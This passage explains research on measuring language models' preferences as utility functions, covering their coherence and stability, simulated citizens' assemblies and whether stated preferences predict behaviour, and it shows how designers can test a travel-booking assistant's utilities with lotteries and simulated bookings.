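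They then tried to replace one model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, another language model played six Americans, each with a profile drawn from census data and a randomly assigned political party, and each of the six voted. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to choose each option as often as the simulated citizens did. On new questions, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, it chose the option with its highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training.

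As in RLHF, vote shares don't measure how strongly people feel, so the model can learn to favour a majority with weak preferences over a minority with strong ones. Unlike members of a real assembly, these citizens voted without deliberating. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

Simulated citizens may also give answers that are inconsistent with one another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested language models that estimate what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that Ana would pay $60 for one ticket and $25 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay up to $35 to exchange the second for the first. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' estimates. Votes are simpler answers than prices, so this doesn't refute the assembly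 experiment, but designers should check simulated citizens for consistency before training on them.

### Whether these preferences are stable

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar answers in seven languages, with different wording, and in the middle of a long programming task. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these conditions. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) later varied the details of outcomes in ways that should make them steadily better or worse, and found current models substantially less coherent than earlier work had suggested. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it.

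These findings could all be true, because a model can rank 500 unrelated outcomes consistently and still make mistakes when two outcomes differ only slightly. Most pairs on a long, varied list are easy to tell apart, but an assistant's bookings often depend on small differences.

Stated preferences may also fail to predict what a model does. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that the Utility Engineering experiments asked models what they preferred and didn't observe their real choices. It cites Yamin and colleagues, who examined revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence.

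Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They first repeated the measurements on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of new choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was on offer.

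| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Promise of a high-ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong instruction to do well, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Promise to fund something harmful, against no promise | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other two show that the judges could detect differences in quality and that the models didn't ignore what was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that preferences affect a model's behaviour in other contexts.

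This matters a lot if we want to know whether a model has goals of its own, but less for Ana's assistant, which should write equally good emails whether or not it favours the outcome. The assistant's designers need to know whether its bookings follow the utilities they intended.

### Checking the utilities of a trained system

Designers can adapt the Utility Engineering test for this purpose if they include lotteries. Suppose they have trained an assistant on Ana's utilities, in which arriving an hour late has a utility of 0.7. If they ask only about sure outcomes, an assistant that uses Ben's 0.9 instead will also get a perfect score. They should offer the assistant a choice between a certain one-hour delay and a connection, and vary the connection's chance of success. If the assistant rebooks when the chance is 85% and keeps the connection when it is 95%, its utility for the delay is between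 0.85 and 0.95, closer to Ben's than to Ana's.

They should then repeat the measurement with other prizes, as they did with Ana herself, and include lotteries that were not in the training data, because an assistant may have memorised the 70% switching point without valuing other gambles correctly. For example, a route with a 50% chance of arriving on time, a 40% chance of an hour's delay and a 10% chance of missing the trip should be as good as a 78% chance of arriving on time. If the assistant switches at 65% rather than 78%, its choices under risk don't fit the intended utilities, even if it ranks every sure outcome correctly.

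The order of the options can also affect the choice. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose consistently when they changed the amount to $1,000 or $10,000. They interpret the "A" answers as expressing indifference, and averaging the two orders improved the fit of their utilities. But averaging could hide a fault in a booking system. If the assistant picks the first option on the menu whenever the chance of success is between 60% and 80%, averaging may give a switching point of 70%, even though the order of the menu decides Ana's booking throughout that range.

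Agreement rates are also a poor measure of success. An assistant that makes the intended choice 90% of the time could lose almost no expected utility if its mistakes are all between nearly equal options, or a great deal if they include missed trips. Designers can instead use the intended utilities to report how much expected utility each wrong choice loses. Rebooking Ana loses 0.05 when she has a 75% chance of making her connection and 0.29 when she has a 99% chance.

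Finally, the designers should test the same choices in simulated bookings, in which the assistant reads timetables and buys tickets, because its questionnaire answers may not match its actions. If it says it would keep a 75% connection but cancels one during a booking, they should go by the booking.
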